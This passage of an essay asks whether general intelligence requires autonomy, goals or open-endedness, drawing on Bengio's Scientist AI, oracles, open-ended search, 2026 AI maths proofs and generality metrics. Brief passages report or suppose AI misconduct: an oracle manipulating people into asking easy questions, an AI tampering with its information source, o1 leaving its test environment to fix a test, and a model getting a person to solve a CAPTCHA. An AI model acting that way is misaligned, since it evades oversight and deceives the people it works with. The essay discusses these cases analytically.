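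A scientist also has to decide which experiment to do next, which sounds like the work of an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that it can be a calculation. The value of an experiment is its expected information gain, or how much it should reduce our uncertainty about which theory is true:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{theories})-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{theories}\mid\text{result})\big],$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible results. Suppose an illness is equally likely to come from a virus or a toxin, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. One test is positive in 80% of viral cases and 20% of toxic ones, and its expected gain is about 0.28 bits. Another is positive in 60% and 40%, and its expected gain is only 0.03 bits. The Scientist AI would propose the first test, people would carry it out, and the result would go into the data for the next round.

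It is debatable whether this avoids goals. The system doesn't prefer viruses to toxins, but it ranks experiments by what they would achieve. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that an AI designing real experiments might find ways to tamper with the source of its information. They suggest ruling out such methods and having the system plan for an imaginary world in which it plays no part.

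The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether a system built this way would be as capable as the best agents. If such a system were that capable, it would show that a mind can understand nearly everything without initiative or goals of its own. But people would have to carry out every project it advised on, so whether we called it generally intelligent would depend on whether we thought understanding was enough.

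### Oracles

An older version of the same idea is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014), and according to Branwen's summary of that discussion, an oracle could still have goals. If its goal were to answer as accurately as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy questions or try to make the world more predictable.

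Even an oracle that only tries to be right can face a choice between two predictions that would both come true. If everyone trusts it and it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, depositors will stay calm and the bank will survive. Bengio and colleagues would avoid the choice by asking the oracle what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

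Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might aim to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis concerns agents that already have goals, so it doesn't imply that something without goals could be intelligent, though people often cite it to separate intelligence from goals.

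The thesis gives some reason not to require that an intelligent agent set its own goals. If an agent can be equally intelligent whether its final goal is curing diseases or making paperclips, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the agent or a programmer chose that goal.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, claim that current language models are generally intelligent. Responding in February 2026 to the objection that the models lack agency, they accept that the models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user sets them a task. "But intelligence does not require autonomy", they write, in a reply quoted by a reader in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only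 when asked. They suggest that we link intelligence with autonomy because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

The reader, Will Conner, thought this reply was much too quick and needed much more detail and argument. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and thinks neither the remark about people having both nor the one about moral responsibility deals with that objection. The complaint is fair, although Conner doesn't give a reason for the requirement either. Some of the requirement's appeal may come from the word "goals", which covers both subgoals and final goals. A system in a new situation has to form new subgoals, but it doesn't follow that it must form new final goals.

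The Delphi example is quite convincing about initiative. If an oracle answered every question in science, law and medicine, few people would call its intelligence narrow because it never spoke first. The example is less convincing about sustained pursuit. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and managing a project for six months is surely one of those. Yet the evidence they rely on, as listed in Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, includes conversation, olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, all of which a system could show by answering questions.

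Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that language is enough. They cite Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. An oracle that never acts fails this test. But if someone described the kitchen to the oracle and followed its instructions, they might make good coffee, and most of the intelligence used to make it would be the oracle's.

### Patients, insects and employees

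In 1984 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who did very little of their own accord after damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their intellectual abilities were normal, and they became active when somebody prompted them.

Laplane's patients are a better test than the example Bengio and colleagues mention, a person with locked-in syndrome, which causes almost complete paralysis. A locked-in person may want to do many things but be unable to move, whereas Laplane's patients could move and think but seldom began anything. It would be strange to say that their intelligence had become narrow, so a mind can apparently be general with very little initiative.

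As with H.M., the patients had led ordinary lives before the damage. A child who never touched, asked or tried anything without an instruction would probably learn much less, so initiative may be important to how people become generally intelligent. Language models don't need initiative for this, because their developers supply the training data.

Insects, by contrast, have autonomy without breadth. A wasp builds a nest and hunts for food without instruction, but it can do only a few kinds of thing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same point with bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives without requiring intelligence. A thermostat also acts on its own, though people chose its purpose.

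Wasps are a problem for scales that treat self-motivation as a sign of AGI. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), level 0 includes simple controllers, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Level 3 is for agents that can act independently on intrinsic motivation, on the grounds that this takes a high degree of intelligence, and the examples are humans and AGI. But a wasp's motivation is as intrinsic as ours. If the scale means motivation combined with human-like abilities, only the abilities distinguish humans and AGI from wasps.

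An able employee who only follows orders at work seems to have sustained pursuit without the other parts of autonomy, and we would readily call them generally intelligent. But the employee probably chooses some goals at home, such as learning the piano, so they are weaker evidence that general intelligence doesn't require those parts than someone who follows orders in every part of life. That person would be very unusual, and perhaps unhappy, but could still be an excellent engineer and cook.

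Judging which goals are worth having is also an ability. An employer could order this engineer to find the most important problem in the factory and solve it. Doing that well takes a great deal of intelligence, and an engineer who could only solve problems that other people had identified would be less capable. But the employer can test this ability by giving the order, just as we could test an oracle's by asking it which diseases deserve more research. A system can therefore have good judgement about goals without adopting any. If a system with this judgement also sets its own goals, the only difference is that it cares about the result, and caring doesn't enlarge the range of problems it can solve.

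### The question-answerer in a loop

One objection to separating answering from acting starts from Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. He described a tool as a program that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as one that calculates the best action and carries it out. If that is the only difference, anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action, carries it out and feeds back the result. A system that answers questions well enough to plan would then need only that short program to become an agent.

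Bengio and colleagues concede that this could happen to the Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. They propose safeguards, such as a second copy of the system that blocks answers that are too likely to lead to harm, and say laws and treaties will also be necessary. These safeguards may make the loop less dangerous, but they don't address the conceptual objection.

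A better reply is that the objection supports part of the separation. The short program contains no knowledge of medicine, law or engineering. If the system can run a hospital once it is in the loop, its answers must already have contained nearly all of the competence. The goal came from the user and the initiative from the program, so neither made the system more general.

The reply works less well for sustained pursuit, because a system that answers questions well may still be a poor agent. If it chooses the right step 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a job of 100 steps only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of the time. To do better, it has to notice and repair its mistakes and keep track of what it has already tried. Ordinary exam questions don't test this, so to find out whether a question-answerer has the ability, we have to put it in the loop and give it a long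 task, as METR does. If it keeps failing, it can't do a large part of ordinary human work, which is a good reason to call it less general.

Two further arguments suggest that the separation won't last in practice. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking an AI tool for the best plan given the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, and its owner might well agree.

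The other argument is about training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and a model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. This is some evidence that training for capability tends to produce more agent-like systems, however general intelligence is defined. But both models were working on tasks that people had given them. Finding unexpected ways to complete those tasks takes skill at sustained pursuit, but it doesn't require the models to have final goals of their own.

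## Open-endedness: finding new things to learn and do

Researchers call human science open-ended because its answers keep leading to questions that nobody could have asked before. Science therefore never finishes, unlike an engineer's search for the most important problem in a factory, which eventually ends. Some researchers think the most advanced AI will need to be open-ended too.

### Novel and learnable

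Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let $L(t,T)$ be the error the observer can expect when predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

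$$\text{novel: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } L(t,T')>L(t,T)$$

$$\text{learnable: for all } t<t'<T,\quad L(t',T)<L(t,T)$$

The first condition means that every product is eventually followed by a less predictable one. The second means that seeing more of the series always makes any later product easier to predict.

Suppose each lesson in an endless course builds on all the earlier ones, and a student who has attended $t$ lessons makes $T-t$ mistakes when guessing what lesson $T$ will contain. After three lessons, the student makes two mistakes about lesson 5 and six about lesson 9. After a fourth, the student makes one and five. The course meets both conditions because lessons further ahead are harder to predict, and each lesson attended makes them easier to predict.

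A television showing random noise is not open-ended. A viewer can learn that every pattern is equally likely, but after that all the noise is equally unpredictable, so it is no longer novel. A traffic light that repeats the same cycle stops being novel sooner, because anyone who has watched one full cycle can predict every later colour. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a remote control that keeps switching the noise to a new, arbitrary pattern of randomness. That television can keep surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because earlier patterns don't help the viewer predict the next one.

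They count AlphaGo as open-ended within the game of Go, treating the successive versions of the program during training as its products. Its moves surprised experts, and people who studied them played better against it, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. Go is a finite game, so the surprises must run out eventually. The definition therefore lets a system be open-ended up to some time limit.

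The result also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep finding surprising articles that the earlier ones help to explain. But once the reader's memory is full, they forget earlier articles and learnability fails. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues concluded that large language models were general but not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed collection of text eventually stops surprising an observer who has learned what that collection is like. They saw possible ways around this, such as letting a model recombine ideas in its context window and checking the results against an outside measure of validity.

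### Searching without a target

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that the best way to reach a difficult goal is sometimes to stop aiming at it. In work published in 2011, they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit led them into dead ends near it. An alternative method, novelty search, rewarded a robot for ending up far from where earlier robots had. In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness succeeded in only 3.

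The maze's walls helped novelty search, because a robot looking for new places inside a maze eventually has to try the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, the robots could find endless new places outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. Novelty alone is therefore a poor guide when useless variety is unlimited.

POET, which Stanley, Lehman and others introduced in 2019, creates new problems together with the programs that solve them. It repeats four steps:

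1. Copy an obstacle course for a two-legged walker and change it slightly.
2. Keep the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. Regularly try walkers on one another's courses, and move a walker wherever it does better than the current one.

The last step matters because a skill learned on one course can be needed on another. In one run, a walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on one knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. It later returned to the flat ground and walked faster. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers eventually solved courses that direct training could not.

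DeepMind's XLand2 generates three-dimensional game worlds with 25 billion possible tasks. An agent called AdA trains on the tasks it can learn the most from at the time, and gradually becomes able to do tasks it was not trained on. Its abilities start to level off after about a month. POET would also stop producing anything new once its walkers could cross every kind of terrain its designers allowed for.

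### Programs that rewrite programs

Code is a much larger space to search than obstacle courses, and language models can make sensible changes to it. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues used this ability in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites itself. It keeps an archive that starts with a single agent, and in each round it picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but any agent can be. The parent looks at a task it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

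After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version that always built on its latest agent did much worse, so keeping apparently unpromising agents helped. The machine had improved its harness, adding better tools for editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. It did not change the weights of the language model it ran on.

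AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month, searches for algorithms. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any replacement. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with some of the best programs so far to get changes, then scores the results and stores the good ones for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

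Both systems can surprise an expert, but people decide what counts as an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't score more than 100% on its tests, and AlphaEvolve needs a new scoring program for every new problem. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets the agent rewrite the procedure by which it changes itself, but it still needs someone to choose the tasks. (Self-improvement also raises questions of safety, which are separate from whether it makes a system more general.)

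### Does a general intelligence have to be open-ended?

People choose their own problems, as they did in number theory, which is a good reason to think open-endedness might be part of general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues argue that people and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and that a superhuman intelligence would therefore have to be open-ended too.

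But that argument is about superhuman intelligence. Hughes and colleagues don't make open-endedness part of generality, and they describe AlphaGo as open-ended but not general. AlphaGo is a better counterexample than the usual one, biological evolution, which has been producing new forms of life for almost four billion years without understanding anything or being able to take on a task. One could argue that evolution isn't a narrow intelligence because it isn't an intelligence at all, but this isn't true of AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly and can do nothing else.

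Open-endedness could still be necessary for generality without being sufficient, but this is hard to assess because the definition depends so much on the observer. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and keeps a running total, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The best prediction of any later total is the present one, and its expected squared error is $T-t$, the same as in the endless course. The running total therefore meets both conditions, but an observer who tries to predict the individual tosses sees only noise. Hughes and colleagues accept that interest depends on the observer, whose choice of error measure determines what is worth predicting. They require the observer to fix that measure before knowing anything about the system, but this doesn't exclude the running total.

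Few individuals count as open-ended if the observer is humanity as a whole. An excellent nurse who learns new procedures, runs a household and speaks three languages is generally intelligent, but may never discover anything that was unknown to everyone else. We could choose an observer who knows less, such as the nurse's family, but then a chatbot that keeps telling them things they didn't know would also do rather well. Even a great scientist eventually forgets and dies. Cultures last longer because they store knowledge in books and pass it on, so the claim that people are open-ended is much more convincing about cultures than about individuals.

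A more modest requirement than endless invention is that a general system should be able to find problems worth solving, as the engineer in the factory had to. This is also much easier to test. In the autumn of 2026, mathematics provided an unusually good chance to compare solving problems with finding them.

### How much did people direct the proofs?

Between October and November, AI systems proved three famous conjectures, all posed by people. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. In 1991, Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus. In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

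The Unique Games proof was part of OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it released full or partial results on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People chose the problems but did very little to direct most of the solutions.

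The Riemann hypothesis took more human direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, about his work with Claude. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. So a person chose the problem and the approach, and Claude supplied many of the ideas that made the approach work.

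Systems can also find new results without an expert's guidance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Pharos, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, worked alone for 20 hours and found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a recently proved statement in algebraic geometry. Without Pharos, Astra had found no proof even with an expert's guidance.

### Did the proofs contain new ideas?

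Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found that the AI had invented a completely new code for its proof. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, which is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a quick test can detect errors. The AI's code had a strange recursive construction, unlike the standard ones. Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness" in her first reactions, which Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*.

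Another result in the October release is harder to classify, because it was a very big surprise but seems to contain little that is conceptually new. It concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on a single line, at 1/2. The model proved that none of them lies beyond 7/8. Previously, mathematicians had only been able to exclude a narrowing region at the edge. Leech and colleagues rate the result's originality low. The paper contains a new sieve, a method for isolating numbers such as primes, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

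The later proof of the full hypothesis adapts Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler, related problem. His argument uses a kind of differentiation, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude replaced this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the first million whole numbers, the chain has a thousand steps. Theta lifts are not new, but Alpöge thought that a chain of that length would astonish other mathematicians.

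The eminent mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either, but Alpöge's account makes a new connection seem quite likely.

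The proof is more clearly novel than learnable. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and independent checkers confirmed it within a day. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hughes and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2024. However inventive a system is, it stops being open-ended for human observers if its products become too complex for them to understand.

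That judgement may be premature here. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, and mathematicians have already built on the October results. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the zeta function. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with an idea in OpenAI's release and ends 41 days later. This looks like learnability, at least when the observer is a mathematician working with an AI.

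### Can AI pose good problems?

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two pictures of mathematical progress. In one, mathematicians work through a checklist of problems that people have deemed important. In the other, progress is open-ended, and what counts as progress remains negotiable. The proofs of autumn 2026 are extraordinary progress on the checklist, but they are little evidence of whether AI could have written the checklist.

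The direct evidence is less impressive, and most of it predates the proofs. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (March 2026) describes an agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Experts found that many were new to them and worth studying, but the paper concedes that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, the famous question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (June 2026) reports that machine-generated conjectures often reduce immediately to known problems.

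Part of the difficulty is that most systems have had no reason to look for important problems. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that earlier systems aimed to construct particular mathematical objects, or to produce papers that would score well, and did not try to develop taste in choosing problems. It proposes a system that would. Nobody has a good way of measuring success, either. The mathematicians behind *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), who test AI on problems they have solved but not published, consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things. They admit that they have no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does it. (ARC Prize's planned test of innovation would not be specific to mathematics.)

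It may take a long time to recognise a good problem. Khot's conjecture became famous over several years, as other researchers discovered how many questions it would settle. An AI conjecture from this autumn could be just as good without anyone knowing it yet.

In October, the mathematician Cai Yunfeng told the Chinese newspaper 北京日报 (*人工智能批量解题?*, 2026) that AI can try out conjectures but may not be able to judge which problems are worth studying or which methods will lead to new theories. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence so far, but the limit may not last. To prove a major theorem, a system has to invent and choose among many smaller questions, and AI now does this very well. The theorem determines which of those questions are useful. Without a theorem to prove, a system needs some other way to tell important questions from ones that are merely unanswered.

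### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that requires a system to come up with a new theory. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Many of the ideas and observations behind general relativity existed before the theory did. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein had realised that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight, but got only half the right value because he had not yet realised that matter curves space and time. A system that worked this out from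 what was known then would have produced a new physical concept, and it couldn't have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had written it down.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Even a small amount of later text in the training data could reveal the answer.

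The testers' question also matters. If they ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have already posed the problem, and several physicists were working on it by 1912. A better test of open-endedness would give the system everything published by 1911 and ask it what was worth working on. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed either test, so a system's failure would not show that it lacked general intelligence.

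## Is generality a matter of degree or a threshold?

Researchers who try to measure generality usually end up with a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality for agents and, according to Lassiter and Bent, criticise Morris and colleagues for having only the categories "narrow" and "general". Other thinkers believe there is a threshold below which a mind has only a collection of separate skills and above which it can eventually learn nearly anything.

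### Separating capability from generality

In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) consider an ordinary pocket calculator general for multiplication, even though it can't multiply numbers that are too long for it, because it fails only when the problems get too hard. They would not say the same of a calculator that could multiply only even numbers, because it would fail on easy problems such as 3 × 5 while solving harder ones such as 4,816 × 7,392.

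Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a measure. They plot an agent's success against the difficulty of the tasks. If $\psi(h)$ is the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves, its capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

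Its generality is the inverse of a quantity they call spread:

$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{S},\qquad S=\sqrt{2M-\Psi^2},\qquad M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

$M$ is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. For a given capability, $M$ is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The spread is then zero and the generality is infinite. An agent with the same capability that fails some easy tasks but solves some harder ones has a larger spread and is less general.

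Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 5, in five levels with equal numbers of tasks. Agent A solves everything in the first three levels and nothing above them. Agent B solves 60% of the tasks at every level. Agent C fails everything in the first two levels and solves everything in the other three. All three solve 60% of the tasks and have a capability of 3. Their spreads are

$$S_A=\sqrt{2(4.5)-9}=0,\qquad S_B=\sqrt{2(7.5)-9}\approx 2.45,\qquad S_C=\sqrt{2(10.5)-9}\approx 3.46.$$

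| Agent | Generality (2021 formula) | Normalised generality | Generality (2018 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything up to level 3 | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| B: 60% at every level | 0.41 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C: only levels 3 to 5 | 0.29 | −1 | infinite |

The 2021 figure depends on the units of difficulty. If the scale ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 5, B's generality would be about 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also use a normalised version, which is 1 for a perfectly general agent, 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

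The 2018 formula adds up the variance of an agent's results within each level and takes the inverse of the sum. B's variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at each of five levels, so the sum is 1.2 and B's generality is 1/1.2, or 0.83. C's results never vary within a level, so C is perfectly general by this formula even though C fails every easy task. The 2021 formula corrects this.

### Results for people, rats and programs

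Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people. Their normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones. On a test of continuing letter sequences, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable at the same test but less general than most of the people. The programs solved some hard sequences but failed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule.

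Ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 72 they had met before. Most did about equally well no matter how many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low. Overall, people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but there were exceptions. In one simple learning environment, basic reinforcement-learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

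Capability and generality were negatively correlated in only three of 13 comparisons, and one of those correlations was −0.01. This is some evidence against the idea that a system has to specialise to become very good.

But each comparison covered one kind of test, such as mazes or video games. In the maze tests, "generality" means dealing evenly with mazes, so a program that could do nothing else could get a perfect score. Measuring generality in the wider sense would require a single scale of difficulty for tasks as different as mazes, contracts and cookery.

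### Do we need the word "intelligence"?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a good system handles many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores. They keep only the first assumption. Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles don't reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

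They also argue that an average score is not enough, since one system may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest. Agents A and C illustrate this. The formula that Dhar and colleagues give for generality has a serious flaw. They attribute it to the 2021 paper, but it measures how far an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty. It gives A a score of 0.67 and B 0.40, but an agent that solved every task at all five levels would get only 0.31 and so count as less general than B, which fails 40% of the time.

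The flaw doesn't affect their case for looking at the whole curve, but their case for dropping intelligence is weaker. They show that testing a system on $n$ independent tasks instead of one makes the estimate of its average performance about $\sqrt{n}$ times more accurate. This assumes that future tasks come from the same population as the tested ones. But people who care about intelligence often want to know what a system will do when that assumption fails, for example when criminals invent a new kind of fraud.

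### Jagged models

People call a model "jagged" when it succeeds at very hard tasks but fails easy ones. OpenAI reports near-perfect results for GPT-6 Astra on research-level mathematics, but the model fails more than a quarter of tasks in ordinary software. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model's successor solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

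*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests directly for this kind of failure with 544 easy questions in groups of four similar ones. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they were consistently right, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, for only 80.5–92.4% of the groups. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers were on questions about images.

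Some of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, which a model that is right 97% of the time will manage only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also favored difficult questions, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. So the exam shows that leading models still have weak spots, but not how common these are in everyday use. On the whole, these models are much closer to agent A than to agent C.

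Another sign of jaggedness is that no single model is best at everything. If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other does. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the research group Epoch AI's overall index, but loses by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If these small differences are real, at least one of the two models is not perfectly general.

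Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than people at every part of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would already have produced a very large number of results. Two months later OpenAI released its 722 papers, which seems close to the output he described, although its model had failed on most of the problems it tried.

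Jaggedness may come partly from learning mostly typical cases. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small networks that learned to make predictions from boards of records. The right answer depended on five sums that nobody told the networks to calculate. They became almost perfect on ordinary boards, but their probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points on specially constructed ones. They had learned to calculate the sums only roughly, which explained some but not all of the failures.

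Users can't tell in advance when a jagged model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that people's willingness to adopt a model depends both on its average quality and on whether they can find the areas where it is reliable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise point out that a general agent is more predictable. Someone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether a general agent will manage it, but can only guess with a less general one.

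### Whose difficulty?

All of this depends on how we measure difficulty. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while counting mugs without steam can be the reverse. Language models look jagged when we rank tasks by how hard people find them, but so would people if we ranked tasks by how hard a language model finds them.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that complexity varies from one test-taker to another. But we can't give each agent its own scale either. If we ordered tasks by whether a particular agent could do them, that agent would solve everything up to some point and nothing beyond it, so every agent would count as perfectly general.

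Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the tasks themselves, for example from how much memory or computation a solution needs. This avoids favouring people or machines, but there are several ways to do it, and the choice matters. They compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one measure, a flower was difficult if many of the flowers most like it belonged to other species. Another measure was the number of yes-or-no questions needed to classify the flower.

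On the first measure, more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. On the second, the correlation was 0.11. The most general program also differed between the two measures. If measures can disagree this much about 150 flowers, they could disagree far more about all human work. Anyone who claims that one model is more general than another should therefore state which scale of difficulty they used.

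### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that some abilities have a sharp threshold. A script with one symbol per word can express only the words somebody has made symbols for. Once its users have a symbol for every sound, they can write any word in the language, including words nobody has thought of yet. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality.

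Logic circuits are an exact example. An AND gate is on if both of its inputs are on, and an OR gate is on if at least one is. However many of these gates we connect, switching an input on can never switch the output off, so some simple rules can't be built from these gates alone. Adding NOT gates, which reverse their input, removes this limit and lets us build a circuit for every possible rule with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs.

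Deutsch believes that minds have a threshold of this kind. People can create new explanations, and he thinks a mind that can do this can in principle explain anything that can be explained. If another mind could understand something we couldn't, it would have to do so by running some program, which we could also run with enough time and paper. Minds above the threshold would therefore differ only in speed and memory. AGI would be a different kind of program from today's software rather than a better version of it.

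This argument has the same gap as Hassabis's comparison of brains with Turing machines, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it. The circuit result is a theorem about exactly defined gates, but nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove that anything able to explain some things must be able to explain everything.

A rule can also be easy to compute but hard to learn. Suppose a room has 100 switches, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of the switches in some hidden set are on. A very short program can compute whether the lamp is on. But a learner that compares the lamp with groups of switches will see no connection until it tries exactly the right group. There are 161,700 possible groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten. A learner with time for a million comparisons will find a hidden set of three but almost certainly not a set of ten.

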